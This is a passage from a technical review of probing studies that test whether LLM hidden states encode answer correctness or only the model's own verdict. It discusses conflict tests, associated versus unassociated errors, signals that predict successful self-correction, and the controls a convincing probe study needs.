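| OLMo 3 7B | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The self-judgement direction transferred in every case. The correctness direction scored below 0.5 in every case, so it tended to rank wrong answers the model accepted above correct answers the model rejected. An ordinary mean-difference direction, which Lu computed from correctness labels alone, produced the same reversed ranking in all eight tests. The result held after adjusting for the length and probability of the answers.

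The directions transferred similarly to MMLU and the two-option version of TruthfulQA. Lu checked whether the result depended on the words "Yes" and "No" by having the models reply X or Y instead and averaging over both assignments of the letters. For Qwen 2.5 7B, with directions learned from mathematics and tested on MMLU, the AUROC was 0.590 for self-judgement and 0.390 for correctness.

This check also shows how much a model's verdict depends on the answer labels. With "Yes" and "No", Qwen's conflicting cases on MMLU were 112 correct answers it rejected and 189 wrong ones it accepted. With "X" and "Y", the counts were 260 and 32. How well a probe matches the model's self-judgement can therefore depend on how that judgement is elicited.

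### What the conflict test can show

The conflict test heavily penalizes any signal that the model uses for its verdict. Suppose a hidden state contains an estimate of whether the answer is true, the estimate is right 80% of the time, and the model's verdict repeats it. The verdict then conflicts with the truth only when the estimate is wrong. On those cases the estimate would have an AUROC of 0 for correctness, even though it predicts truth well across all answers.

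Lu's results don't show that hidden states lack information about truth, because a representation of what the model takes to be true should match the model's verdict even when that verdict is wrong. The results do more to weaken the claim that a probe uncovers knowledge the model would not express, since asking the model also gives its verdict.

A further analysis by Lu, which used all four groups and compared answers to the same question, suggests that the probe holds some information beyond the verdict. In the transferred correctness direction, the verdict had the larger effect, with coefficients between 0.35 and 0.69, but correctness still had a positive effect after accounting for the verdict (0.10 to 0.23). The hidden states may contain evidence that the verdict doesn't reflect. The remaining effect could also come from reducing the verdict to yes or no, since a model may be more confident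 of the correct answers it accepts than of the wrong ones.

Llama 3.1 8B is a clearer exception. When Lu both learned and tested the directions on mathematics, the correctness direction reached 0.693 on the conflicting cases. Llama's states evidently contained some information about correctness that contradicted its verdict, but the direction did not carry over to films.

The sample also can't show how often correctness and self-judgement conflict in normal use, because it leaves out questions that a model always gets wrong and answers it is unsure about. Lu drew eight answers to each question and kept only questions with at least one correct and one wrong answer. The model then had to be confident about both selected answers, giving "Yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. Only 912 of 17,856 film questions passed these filters for Qwen 2.5 7B. The study covers only simple linear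 directions in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

### Wrong answers that come from real associations

Probes may instead detect whether a model is recalling something about the subject of a question. A model asked where Barack Obama was born might answer "Chicago" because he has strong ties to the city. The same association would give the right answer to a question about where he worked as a community organiser. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared errors of this kind with errors in which the model has learned little about the subject and gives a generic answer.

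They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

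The probes and two simpler baselines then had to tell each type of error from correct answers. For Llama, the AUROC was:

| Score | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

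All five scores detect unassociated errors well, but none detects associated errors reliably. Mistral showed the same pattern. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge rather than whether its answer is true.

Cheang and colleagues also traced how the difference arises. For correct answers and associated errors, attention carries a lot of information from the subject to the last token, so the hidden states there differ widely between questions. For unassociated errors, less information arrives, and the states mostly reflect the wording of the sentence, so they form a cluster that a probe can easily find. But they had already sorted the errors by how much the answer depended on the subject, so some separation by that property was to be expected.

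The subject's fame explains much of the probes' success with unassociated errors. Page views alone reach 0.87, 0.06 below the best probe. Associated errors make up about 29% of errors about the most popular subjects, compared with 16% of errors overall. A probe that does well on a set full of obscure people may therefore miss many of the errors users encounter when asking about well-known people.

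On associated errors, the best probe reaches 0.69, while answer probability and fame do no better than guessing. This is in one respect more favourable to probes than the paper's conclusion suggests, because the hidden state must contain information that the two baselines lack. That information may be evidence about truth, or it may only reflect that some kinds of question, such as those about birthplaces, tend to produce these errors. A probe of an earlier layer might also do better, because this one read only the final layer, where truth probes rarely work best.

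Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors, while keeping its correct answers. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. It therefore refused questions that had led to associated errors about as often as those it had answered correctly. When it was trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of the new questions that had led to such errors.

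Cheang and colleagues did not ask the models to judge their own answers, so the results don't show whether probes detect associated errors better than self-judgement does.

### Signals that predict successful corrections

An experiment on self-correction provides some of the best evidence that a model's hidden state can contain more information than the model's stated judgment of its own answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 TriviaQA questions and state its confidence. They then showed the model its answer, asked whether it was correct, and asked for a second answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

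When asked to judge its own answers, Gemma approved 98% of the correct ones and 68% of the wrong ones. A probe on the hidden state at the line break after the answer, before the request for a verdict, predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. This agrees with Lu's finding that the state at the end of an answer predicts the model's later verdict on it.

Another test used 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed on its second attempt, about a third of them to right answers. Neither stated confidence (AUROC 0.524) nor the strength of the verdict (0.531) predicted which new answers were right. A combination of the output measures reached 0.475, while the probe reached 0.614. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the output measures reached 0.568 and the probe 0.774.

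Kumaran and colleagues also trained a classifier on the words and lengths of the questions and answers. It predicted whether second answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.585. If that figure covers the same 856 answers, the probe of Gemma's hidden state scores only about 0.03 higher than this classifier. Adding the classifier to the output measures did not improve predictions, but that doesn't make the probe's lead over the classifier any larger.

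Difficulty could explain this result too, since a model is more likely to correct an error on a question it can sometimes answer. To control for this, Kumaran and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question and added the share that were correct to their baseline. The probe still improved the predictions significantly. This is a strong control because it measures how difficult each question is for Gemma in particular. But the improvement was far more significant than it had been for the 856 changed answers without the control, so this analysis probably covered a larger set of answers and may not rule out difficulty for the changed answers alone.

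In another version, the model had to judge wrong answers written by GPT-4o. The probe then predicted successful corrections much better, with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.86. But the model only had to know the right answer to replace the wrong one, and it may already have been able to answer many of the questions. A probe that only detected easy questions could therefore also do well.

Kumaran and colleagues also changed the hidden states. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages left Gemma almost unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original state at the line break in a single layer brought back about 74% of the lost ability. Restoring states at some later positions had no effect, even though probes could read the verdict there. The state at the line break therefore contains information that the model can use to detect errors. But replacing only that state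 with an average didn't reduce the model's ability, because the last token of the answer carries much the same information. These interventions concern the verdict and don't show that the model uses the signal that predicts successful corrections.

### Controls for a convincing probe study

A correctness probe can beat a weak baseline for any of the reasons above. To show that it has found knowledge specific to the model and missing from the output, a study now needs several comparisons:

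- A classifier trained on the same labels but given only the text, along with simple facts such as the subject's popularity.
- A probe on the hidden states of another model that is at least as capable. Results on disagreements are useful, but only next to results on the full test set.
- The model's own verdict, as a probability and with more than one wording of the request. Answers on which the verdict is wrong deserve a separate score.
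- Separate scores for errors that come from strong associations, or that the model repeats every time, and for errors that look like guesses.
- Comparisons between right and wrong answers to the same question, so that recognising hard questions doesn't help.
- Tests on subjects and kinds of error that were absent from the training data. The control tasks described earlier can show how much a probe memorises, but they don't replace such tests.
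- An intervention that changes the hidden state, if the study claims that the model uses the information.

The first three comparisons can be combined into a single test using conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues proposed. The baseline would include the text, the other model's hidden states, the verdict and the answer probability. The test would measure how much the model's own hidden states add to this baseline on unseen questions. It avoids a problem with testing on disagreements alone, where the way the questions are chosen puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. It also leaves out of the measured gain any information that one could get by asking the model.

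The probe that predicts successful corrections comes closest to passing such a test. Kumaran and colleagues compared it with the model's stated confidence, its verdict, the text and the difficulty of the question, but not with another model's hidden states. A probe on a second model reading the same question and wrong answer might predict equally well whether Gemma will correct the answer.
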